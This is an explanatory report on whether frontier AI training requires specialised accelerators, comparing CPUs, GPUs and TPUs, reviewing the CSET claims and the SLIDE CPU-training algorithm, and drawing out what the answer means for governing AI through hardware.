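# Are AI accelerators necessary for frontier machine learning, and what does the answer mean for governing AI through hardware?

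## What is being disputed, and which chips count as AI accelerators?

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend, are computer chips made for the arithmetic of neural networks and sold for use in data centres. A frontier AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of these chips to China. Those restrictions, and many proposals for steering AI by controlling or monitoring hardware, rest on the premise that nobody can do leading AI work without AI accelerators.

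In 2022 the researcher Jan Hendrik Kirchner questioned that premise. He observed that proposals for governing AI through computing power repeatedly relied on the simplifying assumption that advanced research requires specialised chips. Most cutting-edge work did run on them, but he was unsure whether they were "necessary or merely convenient". A new method for training networks on ordinary processors had prompted the question. He doubted that the method would change much, but the question does not depend on it.

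Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, called AI chips "necessary for leading AI research and implementation". CSET's longer report *AI Chips* (April 2020) adds that the chips must be state of the art. Its reasons are money and time: the same work on older or general-purpose chips would cost tens to thousands of times more, so nobody could stay at the frontier using them. CSET acknowledges in a note to the report that AI algorithms can run on ordinary processors. Its claim that AI chips are "necessary" is therefore weaker than a claim that frontier work is impossible without them, and a change in prices or methods could make it false.

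### How much arithmetic a model takes

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, the developer feeds the network examples (for a language model, pieces of text called tokens, each a word or part of one), measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them. One inference takes far less computation than training. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite figures of 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 3 × 10¹¹ for one inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. With hundreds of millions of users, though, inference can use more computation in total than training.

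A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has covered and FLOP/s to its speed. A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Epoch AI explains that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Speed also depends on utilisation, the share of the chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. Processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes behind its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%.

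For most language models, two numbers are enough to estimate the size of a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per token. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations and adds 4. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens count each time. In models that send each token through only part of the network, only the active parameters count. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which by the formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

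The formula does not refer to any type of chip. Any processor that multiplies and adds can in principle do part of the computation, and the dispute is over how long that takes and how much it costs.

Two estimates show the scale of frontier training. In a table from mid-2025, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as much. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited Grok 4's training run that September as the largest to date. If an H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of that, training GPT-4 in a hundred days would take about 5,800 H100s, and training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 145,000.

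The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates. The GPT-4 figure rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of a speculative estimate, a class whose 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The Llama figure is much firmer because it comes from a known parameter count and dataset size, and it is within a factor of two of the GPT-4 figure. For Grok 4, Epoch AI warns that it worked largely from public statements by xAI, "which are often vague". Such estimates also normally exclude the experiments that came before the final training run.

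No estimate even this reliable has been published for the closed models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and developers often treat training compute as proprietary. A LessWrong discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, contains an informal guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the computing capacity that AI companies held in late 2025. The frontier therefore probably lies above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, by an unknown margin. Training runs at GPT-4's scale have become ordinary. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that one site could complete more than twenty of them in a month.

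### A range of chips

Chips differ in memory bandwidth as well as in FLOP/s. A processor must fetch each parameter from memory before multiplying by it, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. Accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, so the chip can read all of it about 48 times a second. A standard model must be read in full for each token it writes, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

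Interconnect, the links between chips, matters when a model is too large for one chip. The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, ten times the memory of an H100, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. Many chips must therefore each hold part of the model and constantly exchange data, so slow links leave the processors idle.

The general-purpose processor (CPU) is at one end of the range. It runs ordinary programs on a modest number of powerful cores, which work through varied instructions one after another. It usually uses ordinary memory. Some recent CPUs also have matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step.

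A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simple units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Designers built it to colour millions of pixels, and neural networks happen to need the same kind of work. Gaming cards have matrix units too. *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), Codesota's hardware registry, lists Nvidia's RTX 5090 at about 210 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. That is about a fifth of the H100's peak. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory.

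Data-centre GPUs descend from gaming cards. The H100 and its successor, the B200, keep the parallel design and add high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and fast direct links to neighbouring chips. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory and can read 8 terabytes a second from it. Google's TPU is more specialised. It is a custom chip, or application-specific integrated circuit, designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, and it has no graphics functions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s.

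Pistillo and colleagues describe logic chips as covering a spectrum of specialisation, and no single feature marks the point where accelerators begin. Epoch AI decides case by case which chips to include in its catalogue, *Machine Learning Hardware*. It includes a chip if developers of notable models have trained on it, or if its description, number formats or product family show that the manufacturer meant it for machine learning.

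Policy writers define AI chips differently. CSET includes GPUs, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs and certain custom chips, and even counts a GPU that forms one part of a larger chip, so a gaming card plausibly qualifies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for high-end, data-centre-grade chips aimed at AI, which excludes gaming cards. Training a frontier model on gaming cards would therefore refute the claim that frontier AI needs AI chips under the narrower definition, but not under the broader one.

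### Specialised, new, and in large numbers

People who say that frontier AI needs AI chips may mean that the chips must be specialised, that they must belong to the latest generation, or that the developer must have many of them. A developer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A company with 100,000 five-year-old accelerators has many specialised chips, but none from the latest generation. A university laboratory with eight of this year's chips has the latest hardware but too little of it, and it cannot train a frontier model either.

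CSET combines specialisation and newness when it writes of "leading-edge, specialized" chips, so evidence that one matters can be mistaken for evidence that the other does. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to better chips. These figures bear on newness and numbers, but they don't show how much specialisation matters, because the industry already relied on specialised chips.

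"Necessary" also has more than one sense. Something is strictly necessary if the work cannot be done without it at any price. The arithmetic for training GPT-4 would take about 7,600 years on a single RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation, so large numbers of chips are strictly necessary for a run of that size. It is harder to argue that specialised chips are strictly necessary, since enough slower chips can perform the same number of FLOP, provided the links between them are fast enough.

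AI accelerators are economically necessary if nobody can afford the alternative. This depends on the cost penalty, which is how many times as much the same useful computation costs on substitute hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. A penalty of two would raise that to about $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. A penalty of 100 would raise it to $49 billion, more than Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI put at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Economic necessity is a matter of degree and depends on the buyer, since a government may be able to afford a penalty that a start-up cannot.

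Accelerators are competitively necessary if developers using substitutes would fall too far behind rivals for the result to be worth much, even where the substitutes are possible and affordable. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a developer whose hardware delays a run by a year finishes when competitors are training with about five times as much compute. Developers do give up scale for speed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI declined to spend more time and compute on GPT-5 because of strong market pressure. Unlike the other two kinds of necessity, this one depends entirely on what rivals have, so it would disappear if every developer lost access to accelerators at once.

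### Why governance proposals focus on chips

Hardware-based governance means steering AI development by controlling, counting, monitoring or modifying the chips it uses. Export controls are the established form. Sastry and colleagues discuss others, including an international registry of AI chips, a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs, and physical limits on how many chips can be linked together. They argue that hardware is easier to govern than algorithms or data, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are published and which no authority can then recall. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a chip that one person is using at full capacity is unavailable to anyone else. Large training runs also need data centres that are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power.

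Few firms make AI chips. Epoch AI reports that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest features, and that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge notes that some steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trade-control lists has between 6 and 59. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

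Data-centre AI chips are also a small target for regulation. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, they made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government can therefore regulate them and leave ordinary computing alone, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. That option depends on the premise Kirchner questioned, that frontier work needs accelerators. If CPUs or gaming cards could do the work at a tolerable penalty, regulators would have to track office servers and gaming computers as well. Some control at the factory might still be possible, because TSMC also makes many other kinds of chip, but it would have to cover far more products and buyers.

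## Why do AI accelerators train neural networks faster than general-purpose processors?

How much more it costs to work without accelerators depends on where their speed comes from. CPU makers can copy some of the sources, and have done so in recent years. Others lie outside the processor, in its memory and in the network that connects it to other chips.

### Arithmetic in place of control logic

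An ordinary program is full of decisions, and the next instruction often depends on the result of the last one. Much of a CPU core therefore consists of circuits that reduce waiting by predicting which way a decision will go, starting later instructions early, and fetching data before the program needs it. Multiplying matrices involves almost no decisions. The programmer knows the order of the operations in advance, and most of them are independent, so a chip designer can leave those circuits out and fill the space with multipliers.

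Google put its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) into its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that control circuits covered 2% of the chip. The chip was at most half the size of an Intel server CPU of the time, yet it held 65,536 units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total.

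A GPU is more flexible, but it sends each instruction to a whole group of arithmetic units, which spreads the overhead of handling that instruction over many operations. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Hennessy (2026) writes that chips designed for one kind of work won out because they have more efficient parallelism and less control overhead. CPUs also do some arithmetic in parallel. The vector instructions on a recent Intel server core act on thirty-two 16-bit numbers at a time. But a CPU must also run everything else well, which limits how much of the chip its designers can give to arithmetic.

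### Matrix units and shorter numbers

Fetching a number can take more energy than multiplying it. A matrix unit saves energy by using each fetched number several times. Nvidia introduced its version, the tensor core, in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first tensor core as multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices and adding a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add operations in one clock cycle. Each of the 32 numbers in the two multiplied matrices takes part in four multiplications. The TPU's matrix unit is a 256 × 256 grid in which each input passes from cell to cell and takes part in 256 multiplications.

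Larger units are harder to fill. Jouppi and colleagues modelled a TPU with a 512 × 512 grid and found that it would run slightly slower on average than the real chip, which has a 256 × 256 grid. One of Google's models used matrices of 600 × 600. The 256-wide unit covers such a matrix in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds in total. The 512-wide unit needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. The same problem affects current chips. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* notes that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, uses blocks 64 numbers wide in one part of its design. Recent TPUs work best with multiples of 256, so they fill the remaining space with zeros and waste cycles and power on them. A specialised chip keeps its full advantage only if developers design their models to suit it.

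Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and less energy. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area. The first TPU used 8-bit integers, which were usually precise enough for running trained models. Training at that time needed floating-point numbers, and Google bought GPUs for it.

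Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained hardware for 16-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that these two changes together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. The added hardware has taken chip space from 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific computing needs. The 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

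### Memory and links

Nvidia began to use HBM in data-centre GPUs in 2016. HBM connects to the processor through a very wide interface, so many bits travel at once. But Del Sozzo and colleagues find that, across the best Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit performance grew by 69% a year and memory bandwidth by only 30%. Each new chip must therefore do more arithmetic with each byte it reads to avoid sitting idle. Running thousands of operations in parallel lets a GPU work on some while others wait for data, but the GPU still cannot use data faster than the memory delivers them.

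Links between chips matter even when a model fits on a single chip. In the simplest arrangement for training, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After every step, the chips average the parameter changes they calculated, and none can begin the next step until the averaging is complete. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) describe the training of very large models similarly in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, as many accelerators working in step over very high-bandwidth networks.

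Slower processors make the exchange harder. If a developer replaces each accelerator with thirty CPUs, the total arithmetic stays the same, but thirty times as many processors have to exchange a full set of changes. However, supercomputers built from CPUs also have fast networks, so a fair comparison should not credit the accelerator with the whole benefit of its network.

### One multiplication on three processors

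A single matrix multiplication shows how these features combine. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces about 16.8 million results, and each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

2 × 4,096³ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP

At 16 bits, each of the two input matrices and the output matrix fills 34 megabytes. The processor must therefore move at least 0.1 gigabytes to and from memory, and it performs about 1,400 FLOP for each byte moved. If it can calculate and move data at the same time, the job takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

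time ≥ the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The CPU in this comparison has 128 cores running at 2 GHz, which is close to the largest Intel server processors of 2025. The vector units in each core can do 128 FLOP per clock cycle at 16 bits, which gives the chip a peak of 33 trillion FLOP/s. The matrix units that Intel has built into its server cores since 2023 can do 1,024 FLOP per core per cycle, for a peak of 262 trillion FLOP/s. Twelve channels of ordinary server memory supply about 0.61 terabytes a second. Codesota lists a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, which has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second.

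| Processor | Peak at 16 bits (trillion FLOP/s) | Time for the arithmetic | Time to move the data | FLOP per byte at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, vector units only | 33 | 4.2 ms | 0.16 ms | 53 |
| Same CPU, matrix units | 262 | 0.52 ms | 0.16 ms | 430 |
| H100 | 989 | 0.14 ms | 0.03 ms | 295 |

Arithmetic speed is the limit in all three cases, since 1,400 FLOP per byte is well above every figure in the last column. The H100 finishes about 30 times as fast as the CPU using vector units and 3.8 times as fast as the CPU using matrix units. If the CPU used vector units and 32-bit numbers, as much older software does, its peak would halve and the H100 would be about 60 times as fast. That factor of 60 is the product of 2 for shorter numbers and 8 for matrix units, both of which Intel's cores already offer, and 3.8 for the greater amount of arithmetic the H100 can do at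 once.

Running a language model for one user changes the result because the processor multiplies each matrix by a single column of numbers. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes only 34 million FLOP, but the processor still has to read 34 megabytes, so it does about one FLOP per byte. The H100 needs 10 microseconds to read the matrix from memory and 0.03 microseconds for the arithmetic. The CPU needs 55 microseconds to read it, and its matrix units don't shorten that time. The H100 is therefore 5.5 times as fast, which is the ratio of the two memory bandwidths.

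When developers process many tokens together, the chip can use each parameter many times per read, so arithmetic again limits its speed. On the H100, this takes about 350 tokens for a matrix of this size. Training processes far more than that in each step, so peak FLOP/s predicts training speed better than it predicts the speed of a chatbot serving one person.

All these times are lower bounds calculated from clock speeds and specifications. Real software takes longer, and a CPU may lower its clock speed when all its matrix units are busy.

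### What Google measured

Google's 2017 paper compared processors on real applications. Until 2013, Google saw little reason to buy special hardware because the few programs suited to it could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. Then it projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force its data centres to double in size. Jouppi and colleagues designed and built the TPU and had it running within 15 months of starting the project.

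"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" compared Google's TPU with two chips from the same period, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and one of the two GPUs on Nvidia's K80 card. The six test applications represented 95% of the demand for neural-network inference in Google's data centres. The TPU averaged 29 times the speed of the CPU and 15 times that of the GPU when the results were weighted by how much Google used each application. The unweighted geometric means were 14.5 and 13 times. The TPU also did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU, counting the power of the whole server.

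Speedups varied widely around these averages. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one image-recognition network but only 1.2 times as fast on a network for processing sequences. The difference came largely from memory. The TPU's memory was slower than the CPU's, at 34 gigabytes a second against 51, and the chip had to perform about 1,350 operations for each byte of parameters it read to reach its peak speed. The image network required 1,750 operations per byte, and the sequence network required 96. In the paper's model of the chip, giving the TPU the K80's memory, which had about five times the bandwidth, roughly tripled the weighted average speed, while raising the clock speed by half made almost no difference.

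Some of the TPU's lead came from response-time limits. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds, so it could not wait to collect large batches. Under that limit, the CPU reached 42% of its best throughput and the TPU 80%. Training has no such limit, and the paper did not measure training. Its results are also a reason not to treat GPUs and custom chips as one class, because the K80 GPU, which had neither tensor cores nor 16-bit arithmetic hardware, was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as the CPU.

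### CSET's thousandfold advantage

CSET's *AI Chips* (Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, 2020) makes the fullest case that CPUs cannot compete with AI chips. It compares the two for training and for inference, and separately compares new AI chips with old ones. It concludes that AI chips are "tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs", and attributes this advantage to parallel calculation, low precision, faster access to memory, and programming languages that translate AI code efficiently for the chip. The last is software, which a CPU maker could in principle match.

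Khan (2020), in the short companion brief *Why AI Chips Matter*, splits the range from tens to thousands into two factors. Specialised design makes a chip 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as an ordinary chip. State-of-the-art manufacturing, which Khan defines as transistors of 16 nanometres or less, adds a further factor of at least 10 over a chip's three-year life. Multiplying the two gives a combined cost-effectiveness advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

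The top of the combined range therefore compares a new AI chip with a CPU that is several manufacturing generations old. That comparison roughly fits a country that has lost all access to advanced manufacturing, but only the factor of 10 to 1,000 applies to someone who can buy new CPUs. The TPU's advantage of 15 to 30 times over a CPU of its own time is near the bottom of this narrower range, and the K80's results are below the range. Reaching the top takes a chip much more specialised than either, or a CPU with much poorer software.

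At the upper end, CSET says, an AI chip that is a thousand times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's Law, the historical tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so the figure implies one doubling every 2.6 years, slightly slower than the classic rate. The comparison assumes that CPUs improve only as transistors shrink, but Intel's matrix units raised each core's 16-bit peak eightfold through a change in design. At CSET's rate, those three doublings would have taken nearly eight years.

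CSET then argues that cost and speed make it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art AI chips. Its example shows how much this conclusion depends on where in the range the cost multiple falls. CSET says that training a leading system could take a month and cost $100 million. At a thousand times the cost, that becomes $100 billion, which even a government would struggle to pay, and this supports economic necessity for practically everyone. At ten times, it becomes $1 billion, which would have stopped almost every company in 2020 but not a large government. This supports economic necessity for most firms and competitive necessity for the rest, because a rival with AI chips could do ten training runs for the price of one.

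### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Accelerators have improved quickly since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers alone does not count as progress. Most of the gain came when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and about 37 times that of the P100 from 2016.

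Energy efficiency has also risen. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips double their computation per watt about every 2.7 years, and that Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much per watt as the A100 of 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a faster doubling time of 1.6 years for 16-bit work on Nvidia's best GPUs, but their data go back to 2007 and so include the one-off jump from tensor cores. They also criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim of even faster progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which makes progress look almost twice as fast as they find it to be.

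These trends compare accelerators with one another. For the gap to CPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues set Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, beside top Intel and AMD processors of the same year. The B300 cost almost five times as much and drew 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power. They put its 8-bit peak at 4,500 trillion FLOP/s, which by the usual rule means about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits. Combining those figures with the 128-core CPU from the example above, and using the lower power ratio, which matches a 500-watt Intel chip, gives the B300's approximate advantage in peak 16-bit arithmetic:

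| B300 advantage | Over a CPU using vector units | Over a CPU using matrix units |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 69 times | 9 times |
| Per dollar of chip price | 14 times | 1.7 times |
| Per watt | 31 times | 4 times |

The choice of comparison matters as much here as it did in 2020. Per chip, the B300's 4-bit peak of 14,000 trillion FLOP/s is about 850 times the peak of the same CPU doing 32-bit arithmetic on its vector units. These are the same two chips as in the table, but changing the length of the numbers and the circuits used moves the result from the bottom of CSET's range for specialised design almost to the top.

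The figure of 1.7 per dollar probably understates the CPU's disadvantage. The B300's price includes its HBM, while a CPU's owner must buy memory separately, though the B300 also needs a host processor. The accelerator's advantage is larger in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, since a B200 reads data about 13 times as fast as the CPU. A developer's rivals may also pay less than Nvidia's price. Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of Google's TPU v6e at 2.5 times that of the GB300, because it counts Google's cost of procuring the chip and excludes any margin an outside buyer would pay. The CPU's disadvantage against Google in peak arithmetic per dollar would therefore be a factor of about 4.

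Accelerators have also improved in ways that peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 H100s to finish in a hundred days at 40% utilisation. At the same utilisation, it would need about 550,000 of the CPUs with matrix units, or 4.4 million if they used only their vector units. Before cooling and networking, the H100s would draw about 100 megawatts at 700 watts each, the smaller CPU cluster about 275 megawatts, and the larger one about 2,200. A rich government or a very large company could do the run on the smaller CPU cluster, provided that half a million CPUs could exchange data fast enough to keep their matrix units busy 40% of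 the time.

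## Could a different algorithm make ordinary processors good enough?

The estimate of 550,000 CPUs for a training run like Grok 4's assumes that CPUs must do as much arithmetic as the accelerators they replace. A method that needed a hundredth of the arithmetic would shrink that cluster to 5,500 CPUs, and if accelerators could not use the method equally well, they would lose much of their advantage. The best-known attempt at such a method is SLIDE, which prompted Kirchner's question. Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) reported that it trained a network on CPUs 3.5 times faster than standard software did on Nvidia's V100, a leading data-centre GPU of the time.

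### How SLIDE leaves out most of a network

Each unit in a neural network layer multiplies the layer's input by its own list of weights and adds up the results. For any one input, most units in a wide layer produce values too small to affect the answer. Ordinary training computes them all anyway, because it has no quick method for identifying in advance which ones matter.

SLIDE finds the important units with locality-sensitive hashing, a technique from search software. A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code, and a locality-sensitive one tends to give similar lists the same code. A unit produces a large value when its weights resemble the input, so a unit whose code matches the input's code is probably active. Training then works as follows:

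1. Before training, SLIDE hashes each unit's weights and files the unit in several tables, in the bucket for its code.
2. For each training example, it hashes the layer's input and collects units from the matching buckets until it has enough.
3. It computes only those units and treats the rest as zero.
4. It sends the error back through the same units and leaves all other weights alone. If 1% of the units are active in each of two neighbouring layers, only 0.01% of the weights between them change.
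5. As the weights change, it moves units to new buckets, after 50 steps at first and then less and less often.

Each table combines K hash functions, and a unit must match the input on all of them to share its bucket. If p is the chance of a match on one function and SLIDE searches L tables, then

chance of finding the unit = 1 − (1 − pᴷ)ᴸ

One experiment used K = 9 and L = 50. A unit unrelated to the input has a p of about 0.5, so it shares the input's bucket in only 0.2% of tables. A unit with a p of 0.9 shares the bucket in 39% of tables, so a search of all fifty is almost certain to find it. The same search would find an unrelated unit 9% of the time, but SLIDE can stop well before searching every table.

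This replaces one large, regular multiplication with many small lookups scattered through memory. CPU cores handle this well because each can work through its own training example. SLIDE lets the cores write their weight changes to shared memory without waiting for one another, because each example changes so few weights that the writes rarely conflict. A GPU is worse suited to these scattered lookups because its arithmetic units work in groups that carry out the same instruction.

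### What the experiments measured

The main test used Amazon-670K, a dataset for recommending products. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit for each of 670,091 products, for a total of about 103 million parameters. Chen and colleagues ran SLIDE on two 22-core Intel Xeon processors and compared it with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, on one V100. SLIDE took about 2 hours and TensorFlow took 5.5, which made SLIDE 2.7 times as fast. Better use of the CPU's memory raised that to 3.5 times. On a smaller dataset of web bookmarks, SLIDE was 1.8 times as fast as TensorFlow without the memory improvements. Accuracy rose by the same amount per training step with either method, so skipping units did not seem to harm learning.

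SLIDE computed about 3,000 of the 670,091 output units for each example. This cut the multiplications in the output layer, which accounts for over 99% of the work, from 86 million to about 0.4 million, a reduction of more than 200-fold. Yet SLIDE was only about 10 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, probably because hashing and scattered memory access took up much of the time saved.

Two years later the Rice University group behind SLIDE rewrote it with Intel to use vector instructions, 16-bit numbers and a tidier memory layout. Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, tested the new version on three tasks. People often quote its result as a speedup of "up to 7x", but that figure compares the new code with the old code on the same CPU. The comparison with the V100 came out as follows, with the V100's speed set at 1:

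| Task | Parameters | TensorFlow, 112 CPU cores | New SLIDE, 48 CPU cores | New SLIDE, 112 CPU cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 103 million | 0.99 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Labelling Wikipedia articles | 249 million | 0.85 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Predicting neighbouring words | 101 million | 0.89 | 9.2 | 15.5 |

The TensorFlow column is a reason for caution, because TensorFlow on CPUs was almost as fast as the V100, whereas an accelerator can be tens of times as fast as a CPU at dense multiplication. These tasks were therefore a poor fit for a GPU even before SLIDE skipped any computation. The inputs were extremely sparse, with non-zero values for only about 75 of the 135,909 features in an Amazon example. Daghaghi and colleagues also found that TensorFlow could convert less than 10% of the operations to 16 bits, so the V100's tensor cores, which need 16-bit inputs, were little used.

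The hardware comparison was also uneven, because the 112 cores were spread across four server processors and the GPU system had only one GPU. Kirchner noted that the original CPU setup was no cheaper than the GPU one, since it compared a high-end CPU machine with a mid-range GPU machine. Neither paper tested SLIDE's algorithm on a GPU, so the experiments show that a clever algorithm on a CPU can beat a wasteful one on a GPU, but not that CPUs are the better hardware for the clever algorithm.

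Neither paper trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for frontier AI. SLIDE saved so much because nearly all the computation was in one very large output layer. Llama 3.1-405B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 16,384 units in the layer before the output, so its output layer holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.5% of the total. Eliminating that layer's computation would barely reduce the total needed for training. To save much more, SLIDE would have to work throughout the network, where the layers are much narrower and the inputs are dense.

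### Kirchner's assessment

Kirchner first asked what would follow if the results held in general. He estimated that a sevenfold speedup in training would bring advanced AI forward by at least six or seven years. Existing CPU-based supercomputers could be used for AI research. Intel would gain influence because it is a leading CPU designer and one of the few companies able to manufacture state-of-the-art chips. Buyers cut off from AI accelerators could also turn to used commodity hardware, which has a far larger market than used accelerators.

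He concluded that CPUs "probably won't" make a comeback, and gave several reasons. Results that would overturn a whole field seldom hold up, and few researchers had adopted SLIDE three years after its publication, while the transformer had spread through almost all of AI in about the same time. The best hash function depends on the data, and some networks are much less sparse than others. It was also unclear whether the method would still work across thousands of processors.

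His figure of six or seven years depended on a speedup that the SLIDE papers had measured only on a narrow class of models. But the implications for Intel and for used hardware would follow from any method that made CPUs competitive.

### What became of the method

Anshumali Shrivastava, the Rice professor behind SLIDE, founded ThirdAI in April 2021 to sell the approach. InnovationMap's *Houston artificial intelligence startup raises $6M in seed funding* names Tharun Medini, one of SLIDE's authors, as his co-founder. Cervin Ventures (2021), an investor in ThirdAI, published the company's claim that its software, BOLT, trained networks with 1% or less of the usual FLOP.

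In September 2023 ThirdAI (2023) announced BOLT2.5B, which it called the first generative language model trained only on CPUs. ThirdAI trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 40 billion tokens in 20 days, using ten Intel Sapphire Rapids processors. Citing "preliminary evaluations", the company said the model rivalled GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

Training a dense model of that size on that much text would take about 6 × 2.5 billion × 40 billion = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do it in about 18 days. Training GPT-4 took more than 30,000 times as much compute.

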